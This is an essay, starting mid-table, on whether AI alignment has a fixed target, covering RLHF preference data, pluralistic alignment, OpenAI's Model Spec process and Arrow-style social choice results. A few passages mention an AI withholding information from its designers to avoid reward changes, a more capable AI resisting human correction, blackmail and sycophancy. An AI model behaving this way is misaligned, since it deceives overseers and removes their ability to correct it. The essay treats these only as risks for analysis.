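| Assumption | A best solution exists. | A game or a machine usually has an identifiable best behaviour. A model of human preferences doesn't. |
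| Presumption | A finite amount of data is enough to find it. | The recorded choices are few compared with the complexity of what they represent. |
| Presumption | Preferences that shift with time and context still make a good target. | Labelling many examples in a row can change an annotator's preferences, but training treats each choice as independent. |
| Presumption | Choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values. | A record of which answer won leaves out how hard the prompt was and how good both answers were. |
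| Presumption | One model can represent many users by adding up their preferences. | Economists disagree about whether this is possible, and averaging can erase the views of small groups. |
| Presumption | The model's only preferences come from the collected data. | The language model underneath the reward model brings biases of its own. |
| Presumption | Training draws on every recorded preference equally. | Even if it did, a choice about healthcare arguably shouldn't count the same as one about food. |

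Some of these failures look fixable. Developers could buy more data, give more weight to questions about health, or test what the underlying language model contributes. But no amount of data would help if people had no preferences to record, or if one number couldn't represent many people's wishes, which Arrow's theorem gives some reason to suspect. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and others that described learning from feedback as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people supplied enough of it, but this is true only if the feedback consistently measures the same thing.

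Lambert takes the moderate position that a target exists but nobody can fully reach it. This position invites the reply that an approximation may be good enough. According to the 2023 paper, reward models agreed with people on only about 60–75% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. RLHF still made language models easier to use and more effective. Manning explains this by noting that RLHF in practice mostly deals with style and performance, which are easier to handle than the full complexity of human values. The reply is convincing for goldfish poems but weaker where people disagree about what is right, because a model can be useful to nearly everyone and still get those cases wrong.

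### Preferences made in the asking

Training a model on annotators' choices assumes that they already have a preference before they are asked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are "constructed, not basic". People start from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, and work out a preference when they face a choice. In the paper's model, a person judges each option by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then decides.

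An annotator comparing the two replies to the panicking student might find one kinder and the other quicker to use, and only then decide how much each quality counts. The dataset records which reply the annotator chose but not why, and the reasons help predict what the annotator would want in new cases. Someone who knew that the annotator chose the warmer reply out of concern for a frightened person could guess that the same annotator would want a plain answer to a question about train times, but couldn't infer this from the choice alone.

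Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply the idea to measurement. They cite experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients would survive than when told how many would die, although the probabilities were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking is "itself an intervention". A widely used AI system intervenes constantly, so a company that retrains its model on users' reactions is partly measuring the model's influence on them.

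At its most extreme, this view implies that there is no fact about people's preferences for the reward model to get right. Two companies could ask the same people the same question in different words, get different answers, and train different models, and neither model would be wrong.

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the experiments. People in the medical study probably did have a stable preference for surviving, and the wording may have distorted their judgement without creating a new preference. Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice mostly changes preferences that were already weak or uncertain. A person's wish not to be blackmailed by an AI assistant presumably exists before any annotator asks about it. The argument therefore applies best to tone, length and close calls, and much less to the misconduct that Anthropic's audits test for.

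Neither paper claims that alignment has no target. Kanwal and Tran describe one that moves and that nobody can fully reach. Their mathematics includes a term for a person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody can observe directly, so the AI system has to estimate it. They would have the system maximise its estimate within limits on how it may change the person. For instance, it shouldn't set someone's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and the person should still endorse the outcome looking back.

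Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as a target, partly because people's values can change without their learning anything. Trying to serve what a person would want if better informed doesn't help when someone has deliberately taken up a new way of life, since their new values are no better informed than their old ones. If an assistant instead serves whatever the person wants now, it may end up steering what they want.

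Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each AI system with norms for its role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. They argue that annotators already work in roughly this way, because a company that asks them which reply is more helpful or truthful is asking them to apply a standard rather than say what they would enjoy. This also answers much of the argument from construction. A gymnastics judge's score doesn't exist until the judge awards it, but the judge can still get it wrong because the sport has rules for scoring. The difficulty then lies in writing the rules, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to society to decide collectively.

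### Options that cannot be ranked

Even a person with settled values may be unable to rank two options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the case of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Knowing exactly what would follow from each choice wouldn't have made the decision easy, because he would still have had to weigh very different goods against each other.

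Wang's lighter example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Lisbon is cheaper, Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture, and the traveller prefers neither. Philosophers test whether such options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. If the traveller found the cities exactly equal, a €20 discount on the Lisbon hotel should be enough to make Lisbon preferable. A traveller who is still torn after the discount did not find them equal. Such options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, which violates the completeness condition.

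Suppose travellers split 50–50 between Lisbon and Barcelona, 95% of them prefer Lisbon with a discount to Lisbon without one, and they still split 50–50 between discounted Lisbon and Barcelona. A reward model cannot represent these preferences, because under the Bradley–Terry formula discounted Lisbon would have to score about 3 points more than ordinary Lisbon while both scored the same as Barcelona.

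Training would produce scores that are a compromise. If the data contained equal numbers of the three comparisons, the fitted scores would predict that 66% of travellers would choose Barcelona over ordinary Lisbon and 66% would choose discounted Lisbon over Barcelona, although the travellers showed no such preference in either case.

A developer who noticed the poor fit still couldn't tell what caused it. If half the travellers cared only about Gaudí and half only about money, they could produce the same percentages without anyone being torn between the two. Wang makes a similar point about a single choice. Someone who picked Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or thought it over until a preference formed, and the record would look the same in each case. In Wang's view, adding an "incommensurable" button wouldn't help much, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability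 from indifference or uncertainty.

This is a problem for alignment even if nobody disagrees. Wang imagines that all ethics experts agree, with complete certainty, on the values an AI should serve. They might also agree that no exact weighting of those values is correct. For example, a rule for allocating donated livers could rank patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The rule can rank every patient once somebody sets the penalty, but there may be no correct size for it. Wang therefore holds a limited version of the boldest claim, that hard choices have no single correct target, though many answers are still wrong.

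Wang also sketches a partial remedy. An AI could use several reward models that weight the same values slightly differently, and treat a choice as hard whenever they disagree. Say Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. A reward model that gives cost 55% of the weight picks Lisbon by 6.65 to 6.35, and one that gives it 45% picks Barcelona by the same margin. If a small discount raises Lisbon's cost score to 8.2, they still disagree, as the small-improvement test requires, but if a large one raises it to 9, both pick Lisbon. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and someone would still have to decide which weightings are acceptable. But it suggests developers could aim for a range of acceptable behaviour, which a model could reach even if no single behaviour in that range is the correct one.

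Incommensurable options may also cause less trouble in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such options exist, but think a single score is reasonable for buying groceries, solving maths homework and planning travel, because people are usually willing to trade one value against another in those situations. Wang agrees that tossing a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, and notes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without asking it to recognise the hard ones. A minority of philosophers, called epistemicists, go further and hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that choices are hard only because people don't know which is true.

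A chatbot can also avoid this problem in another way, because it usually advises and leaves the decision to the user. Sartre's student may be unable to rank joining the Free French against staying with his mother, but annotators could easily agree that a reply that helps him think is better than one that orders him to enlist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant should handle hard choices like this by informing the person and staying neutral about which option is best. Wang objects that norms for a role can conflict too. Candour and comfort might both matter in the reply to the student, with no correct way to weigh them against each other. That seems right, but a reply that is slightly too comforting does far less damage than a wrong decision about going to war. The problem is more serious for AI systems that act without anyone checking each decision, such as Wang's main examples,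 self-driving cars and organ allocation.

### Whether alignment is the kind of thing people solve

Shortly after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, Sharpe (2025) argued in *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* that "solving" is the wrong word for alignment. A category mistake treats something as a kind of thing it isn't, as when someone asks what colour Tuesday is. Nobody expects a research paper to solve geopolitical stability or permanent marital bliss, because people have to keep managing and renegotiating those things. Sharpe thinks alignment is similar because the aims of people and of advanced AI can't be reduced to a finite list and keep changing.

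Sharpe also asks whom an AI should be aligned with, and finds a problem with every answer. Individual users may want harmful things, and many rated the flattering GPT-4o highly. Companies pursue profit, majorities can oppress minorities, and AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group. Nobody has established an objective morality, and if an AI claimed to have found one, people would need to know that the AI was aligned before they could believe the claim.

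Here Sharpe comes close to saying that no target exists, calling a stable, universally agreed target implausible from the start. The comparisons with marriage and diplomacy support only the mildest claim, that people can reach alignment but not keep it. For example, a couple can agree completely about how to live and still have to work it out again twenty years later.

In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by considering AI agents that work together. They imagine agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company delivering medical aid after an earthquake. The charity wants to help those in greatest need, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if every agent served its own side faithfully, the aid could still go to the wrong people. A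 model that is aligned in testing may therefore not stay aligned once it negotiates with others. Carichon and colleagues call alignment a "dynamic and social process".

A commenter on Sharpe's essay replies that an automated system generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating would count as the solution. A thermostat solves the problem of keeping a room warm in the same sense, although the weather never stops changing. This is a fair answer to the charge of a category mistake, because "solved" can describe a method as well as a final state. But the commenter doesn't show that anyone can build such a system, and agrees with Sharpe that the target keeps changing.

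Another commenter thinks most societies already have a workable answer to whom AI should align with. Competent adults make their own decisions unless those decisions would significantly harm others, and AI companies' usage policies follow much the same rule. This rule would let the panicking student choose between warmth and bluntness. It is less useful for deciding what a model should do by default or what counts as harm.

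Work that never ends can still go well. Medicine will never be finished, since new diseases appear and everyone eventually dies, but surgeons can still set a broken leg so that it heals. Legislatures change the law every year, and people still rely on contracts. Sharpe wouldn't dispute this, and wants the best alignment techniques possible, but sees success as continual adaptation and correction. Leike's view is fairly close to this, since Leike also expects the work to continue.

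Medicine and law can tolerate many mistakes because most of them affect a limited number of people and someone else can correct them. Sharpe doubts this would be true of AI much more capable than people. Parents struggle to pass on their values to ten-year-olds, even though the parents are cleverer and more powerful. People would be weaker than such an AI and could keep correcting it only as long as it let them.

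## The view that the method can be finished but the target needs upkeep

Even if alignment always needs correcting, developers might finish the technical job of making a model follow a stated target. Choosing the target is political, and people have to do it again whenever they change their minds or face something new.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical question, how to make a system act reliably on certain values, and a normative one, which values those should be. No technique answers the normative question by itself. A developer could have an AI learn good conduct by imitation, but would still have to choose whom it imitates. If the AI learned from the behaviour of millions of people instead, someone would have to decide whether to exclude sociopaths.

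Gabriel doesn't think discovering the true moral theory would settle the matter either. Many people would still reasonably disagree with it, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on them. He therefore calls the problem "political not metaphysical" and looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair.

Gabriel suggests several ways to find such principles, and all of them leave work for later. Developers could start from human rights, which people in many traditions already endorse for different reasons. But human rights protect people against the standard threats of their time, and new technology can bring new threats. Developers could also ask what rules people would choose if nobody knew what their position in society would be. People would probably choose different rules for a personal assistant than for a system that helps run public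 welfare, so each new kind of AI would reopen the question. People could also vote on the principles, but voters change their minds. Gabriel adds that past societies accepted serious injustices and that ours may be making similar mistakes, so it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality.

### Why someone has to fill the gaps

An apparently complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example to explain why a reward function, the rule that scores each outcome for an AI system, will almost inevitably leave something out.

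Economists have long accepted that people can rarely write a contract covering every possible event. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce a term about something nobody can observe or describe clearly. Reward designers face similar obstacles. They miss side effects, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a signal a system can learn from. Parties to a contract also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later, planning to renegotiate or let a judge decide. A company does much the same when it publishes a behaviour specification that it expects to revise within months.

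Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The room is empty during training. Later a vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker would walk round the vase, although the worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, because law and custom in effect add a term to it. The worker knows that the employer could deduct the cost of a broken vase, that other employers might hear about it, and that breaking other people's things is wrong.

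Penalising the robot for broken vases wouldn't solve the problem for long. The vase hardly matters if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, but it matters again if the patients believe that it is sacred and that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that loading a community's norms into an AI is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want an AI that, like the worker, predicts how the people around it would judge an action and avoids what they would condemn.

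Such an AI would be the best case for separating the method from the target. If a society's norms changed, the AI would notice and adjust without being retrained. But it could only learn norms that people already have. When people haven't settled whether breaking the vase is acceptable, the worker and the employer can go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems will need special legal institutions for such cases.

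OpenAI similarly compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case, so a government also needs rulings and clarifications. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models won't remove this need, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how a model should trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what that meant and people would have nothing specific to debate.

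In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "living document". The company revises it when staff or outsiders find a problem, when its safety policies change, and when it releases products the old text didn't cover. Anthropic also expects to revise its constitution for Claude. Only some of this upkeep is political. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should relate to teenagers, which involves a judgement about values, and in the same update removed guidance that only older models had needed.

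### Asking the public

If the public is to help maintain the target, developers need a way to find out what people want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec itself, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ, with four possible answers to each. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own.

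To compare these views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the rules in the Model Spec. The Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted it.

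OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. OpenAI didn't check the final wording with the participants.

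According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. There was also substantial support among participants for political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because it could allow large-scale targeted persuasion. The company postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

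OpenAI had a reason to overrule survey participants on tailored persuasion. They considered each request in isolation, and one message to one voter may look harmless even if a system that writes a different message for each of fifty million voters is not. But this weakness affects the whole survey, including the answers where participants agreed with OpenAI.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the participants' criteria in January 2026 and tested them in a new round with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Written criteria partly answer the complaint that preference data leaves out people's reasons. When the criteria scored one answer above another, individual participants preferred that answer a little over 60% of the time, while the group's combined ranking matched the scores on about 75% of comparisons. The criteria are therefore a better guide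 to what the group wants than to what any one member wants.

The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the answer should avoid moral or religious commentary under one criterion and include the Islamic context under another. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each question, and they warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

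One of their examples shows how much can depend on which criteria are kept. A parent asks for help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four remaining criteria include keeping a neutral tone without personal opinions, and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would hardly call the second criterion neutral. Many people would agree with it, but keeping it is still a choice between values, and a language model helped make that choice.

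### Giving different people different answers

Some disagreements don't have to be settled, because a model can give different people different answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could do this.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable. Such a model would set out the main positions if asked whether a universal basic income would help the economy. Researchers could find the range by surveying people, grouping their answers and requiring a minimum level of support. If they set the minimum too low, the model presents fringe claims as respectable, and if they set it too high, minority views disappear. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes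 using RLHF to train a single small model to answer this way. Developers can therefore train a model to give these answers automatically, but somebody still has to choose the minimum level of support.

A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a culture or a philosophical school. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steering towards the values of one user. Steering suits the case of the panicking student, since the 73 people who want sympathy and the 27 who want bluntness can each get the reply they prefer. It works less well when the model has only a broad label to go on, such as nationality, because it may produce a stereotype.

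A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a survey but often unhelpful for giving advice. If 73% of students preferred comfort and 27% preferred bluntness, a model that matched those proportions without knowing which students wanted which would give only about 61% of them the reply they preferred. Comforting everyone would satisfy 73%. The developer also has to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general product like ChatGPT.

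OpenAI thinks no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, so it lets users change the model's tone, level of detail and even point of view, but not override the hard rules. It also distinguishes between defaults that a model may adjust from context, such as style, and defaults that it should abandon only on an explicit instruction, such as truthfulness. This distinction should help prevent a model from starting to flatter a user who seems to enjoy it.

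Personalisation can remove much of the everyday disagreement about length, warmth and style. It does much less to settle the disputes OpenAI's survey found, because most of those are about where the limits should be. Someone who thinks AI shouldn't write tailored propaganda for anybody won't be satisfied with a setting that turns it off only for them. Serving one user's preferences may also harm other people. In one of the requests Hitzig and colleagues used, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Helping the manager would harm the women who applied.

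### Whether the method can be neutral between targets

Gabriel calls it the "simple thesis" that developers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. He doubts it, because the way people build AI probably affects which values they can put into it. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour with the highest total reward, which fits utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest total happiness. Reinforcement learning fits less easily with a right that no amount of benefit to others can override, or with the view that people need enough of something rather than as much as possible.

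Language models have weakened part of this objection. In 2020 Gabriel thought that most existing systems were far from able to follow moral theories that require an agent to understand reasons. A current model can read a rule in ordinary language and discuss its exceptions, and a company can write an absolute prohibition in one sentence. But training on preferences still works by raising and lowering scores, and choices about those scores that seem technical can change whose values survive.

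One such choice is $\beta$, which sets how strongly training keeps a model close to its starting version. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the panicking student either reply. With $\beta$ at 1, the best model would reproduce the annotators' 73–27 split, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would almost never give the blunt reply, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment training may make models less representative of the range of opinion in a population.

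Scoring the public's criteria raises the same difficulty. In the full version, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating that a participant wrote and only that participant rated. This is a reasonable precaution against eccentric suggestions, but it also gives an advantage to whoever wrote the ready-made list.

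Some values are also easier to score than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economics research on why schools might pay teachers a fixed salary rather than reward them for test results. Teachers who get bonuses for results may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a developer who rewards politeness because annotators recognise it easily may get less of some quality that annotators don't recognise.

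It can be difficult to tell which values a model has absorbed. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models apply the decision policies of different organisations. In one area, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. A company that changed its policy and checked only the model's decisions might not notice that the model was still reasoning from the old policy.

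Revising the target also requires a system that allows the revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI that expects its designers to change its reward may withhold information from them to keep its current one. They suggest designing the first reward with later changes in mind, for instance by making the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to value their corrections. A method for preference alignment wouldn't be finished until developers could rely on the AI to allow such changes, even if the method could train it well towards any one target.

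The distinction between method and target still has some use. OpenAI can rewrite a paragraph of its Model Spec and train towards the new version without inventing a new training method. But the method isn't neutral, so the people who choose the target also need some say over settings that look like engineering decisions.

### Who may revise the target

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from several departments approves the final version. Members of the public can comment and may take part in a survey, but OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher the affected rule is in the chain of command. The public therefore has the least influence over the top level, whose rules nobody can override in any conversation. To make that clear, OpenAI renamed the level Root and ranked it above all the others in September 2025, when it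 also incorporated results from the survey, according to its release notes.

There are good reasons for caution with the top-level rules, which cover matters such as catastrophic harm. Few people would want a survey of 1,000 participants to decide how much help a model gives with weapons. But the top level covers more than catastrophes. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section on supporting people's real-world relationships, which discourages language that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant. The public might have a lot to say about how close a person should be to a chatbot.

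Many people have no part in the process. OpenAI's survey required participants to read English, although they could write their explanations in another language. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The largest share came from private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Surveys also can't reach animals or people who haven't been born yet, although Gabriel thinks principles for AI could take account of both.

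*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the best principles are likely to come from a fair process of social deliberation, and expresses hope that developers will find more participatory methods. OpenAI similarly warns that a heavily automated process may not give its decisions enough legitimacy. But it publishes the Model Spec, so outsiders can see its changes and object to them.

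Publishing the Model Spec doesn't provide the neutral third party that incomplete contracts depend on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people are willing to sign such contracts because both sides expect someone impartial to fill the gaps. OpenAI writes, interprets and amends the Model Spec, and decides which objections to accept. An employer and a worker who disagreed about the vase could end up before a judge who works for neither of them, but a ChatGPT user who thinks a rule is wrong can only send feedback to OpenAI.

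## Can conflicting preferences be combined into one target?

Even an impartial judge would need a rule for turning many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, grew out of questions about elections and committees, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to RLHF. Its best-known result is that every rule that uses only people's rankings violates at least one reasonable-looking condition.

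### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose the panicking student could get one of three replies: A is warm, B is blunt, and C asks what exactly is worrying them. Three annotators rank the replies as follows.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Of the three annotators, Ana and Chloe prefer reply A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each annotator's own preferences are consistent. Whichever reply the model gives, two of the three annotators would have preferred the same alternative.

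A reward model can't represent these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) calculate the size of the mismatch in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-to-one majority corresponds to a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores they add up to zero. Training on these choices gives all three replies the same score, just as it would if the annotators had no preference.

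*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, answers can be given scores that agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even with three annotators. This last result assumes that each annotator's ranking is drawn at random, with better answers more likely to come near the top, and that no answer is better than another by more than a fixed factor.

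These assumptions may overstate the threat from cycles. The result describes a panel of fixed size and a growing list of answers. If the list stays the same and its answers differ in quality, adding annotators makes cycles rarer in this model, because the population as a whole ranks the answers by quality. A cycle among three poor answers also does no harm if a majority prefers some fourth answer to each of them. But Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other, also becomes rare as the list grows. With three annotators, quadrupling the list's length roughly halves the chance of having one.

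### Arrow's theorem

Cycles might seem to be a fault of majority voting that a cleverer rule could avoid. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is more general. Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- unrestricted preferences: the rule gives a complete and transitive group ranking whatever rankings people have;
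- unanimity, also called Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on what anyone thinks of C;
- no dictator: there is no single person whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions. In his proof, a set of people is decisive if they always get their way when they agree. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive, and the proof shrinks this decisive set until one person is left.

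The proof first shows that if a set of people can outweigh everyone else on one pair of options, it can do so on every pair. Suppose the group ranks A above B when everyone in the set prefers A and everyone else prefers B. Now suppose the set ranks A above B above C, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The group ranks A above B, and by unanimity it ranks B above C, so it must rank A above C. This holds however the other people rank A against C, so by independence the group ranks A above C whenever everyone in the set does. The same reasoning extends to every other pair.

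Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive together, and the three annotators have the cyclic rankings in the table. Ana and Ben both prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, Ana has won alone, since Ben and Chloe both prefer C to A. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A, so B is above A and Ben has won alone, since Ana and Chloe both prefer A to B. Either way, one person has won on one pair against everyone else, and so wins on every pair. In a larger population, we can split any decisive set of two or more people in two and use the same argument to show that one part is decisive by itself. Repeating this eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

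*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem to RLHF, along with one by the economist Amartya Sen about leaving personal matters to individuals. In Sen's example, a prude and an enthusiast have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let the enthusiast enjoy it. The enthusiast's first choice is for the prude to have to read it, and the last is for nobody to read it. If each decides whether to read it, the enthusiast does and the prude doesn't, yet both would have preferred the prude to read it instead. Personalising models can lead to the same problem, because people have preferences about what a model tells others.

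### Why a reward model counts votes as Borda did

Arrow's theorem leaves open which of its conditions a particular training method breaks. For RLHF, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer each answer to its rivals.

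The reason lies in where training stops. The penalty is at its lowest when no small change to any score would reduce it, and for each answer $a$ out of $n$ this happens when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. The left side is the answer's actual average win rate, and the right side is the rate predicted from its score. The right side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any answer any score.

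The result can be surprising. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But everyone prefers B to C. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, the average win rates are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

The reward model therefore ranks B first. B's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when in fact 60% choose A. If $\beta$, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 0.1, training on this small difference multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 21.

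Including C changes the winner, although nobody ranks C first. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. This violates Arrow's independence condition, and it matters more for language models than for elections. Candidates put themselves forward publicly, but the answers that annotators compare usually come from the model. A developer could therefore change which answer wins by changing how the answers are generated, even if nobody's preferences changed.

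Under Borda, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall, and A would win once slightly more than a third of them did this. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive as a weakness of RLHF, though to exploit it an annotator would need some idea of how others were voting.

It is less clear whether B is the wrong winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people's favourite colours and calls the Borda result counterintuitive, since the winner is not the colour that three of the five like best. But in the 60–40 case, nobody puts B last, while 40% put A last. Suppose A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If A's supporters instead value B at 0.1, and B's supporters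 value A at 0.9, the average is 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from rankings alone which answer does more good.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with unlimited comparisons. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Training on users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, although the information matters far more to the students who need it. Pooling gives the right ranking in some cases, such as when people's preferences vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because opinions on the grants depend on income.

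A reward model can keep disagreement visible by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. One test used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing the reward model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. Judging replies by the bottom of their predicted range cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

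### When RLHF does follow majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, appear to contradict the Borda result. They prove that if exactly one annotator judges each pair of answers, the reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the labels contain one. They consider this assumption realistic because having a second annotator judge every pair would double the cost of annotation.

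Both results are correct because they describe different data. When each pair of answers has a single label, each answer wins or loses the comparison outright, so its average win rate is the fraction of rivals it beat. Training still follows the Borda rule, which ranks answers by average win rate, but on such data Borda gives the same ranking as the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority.

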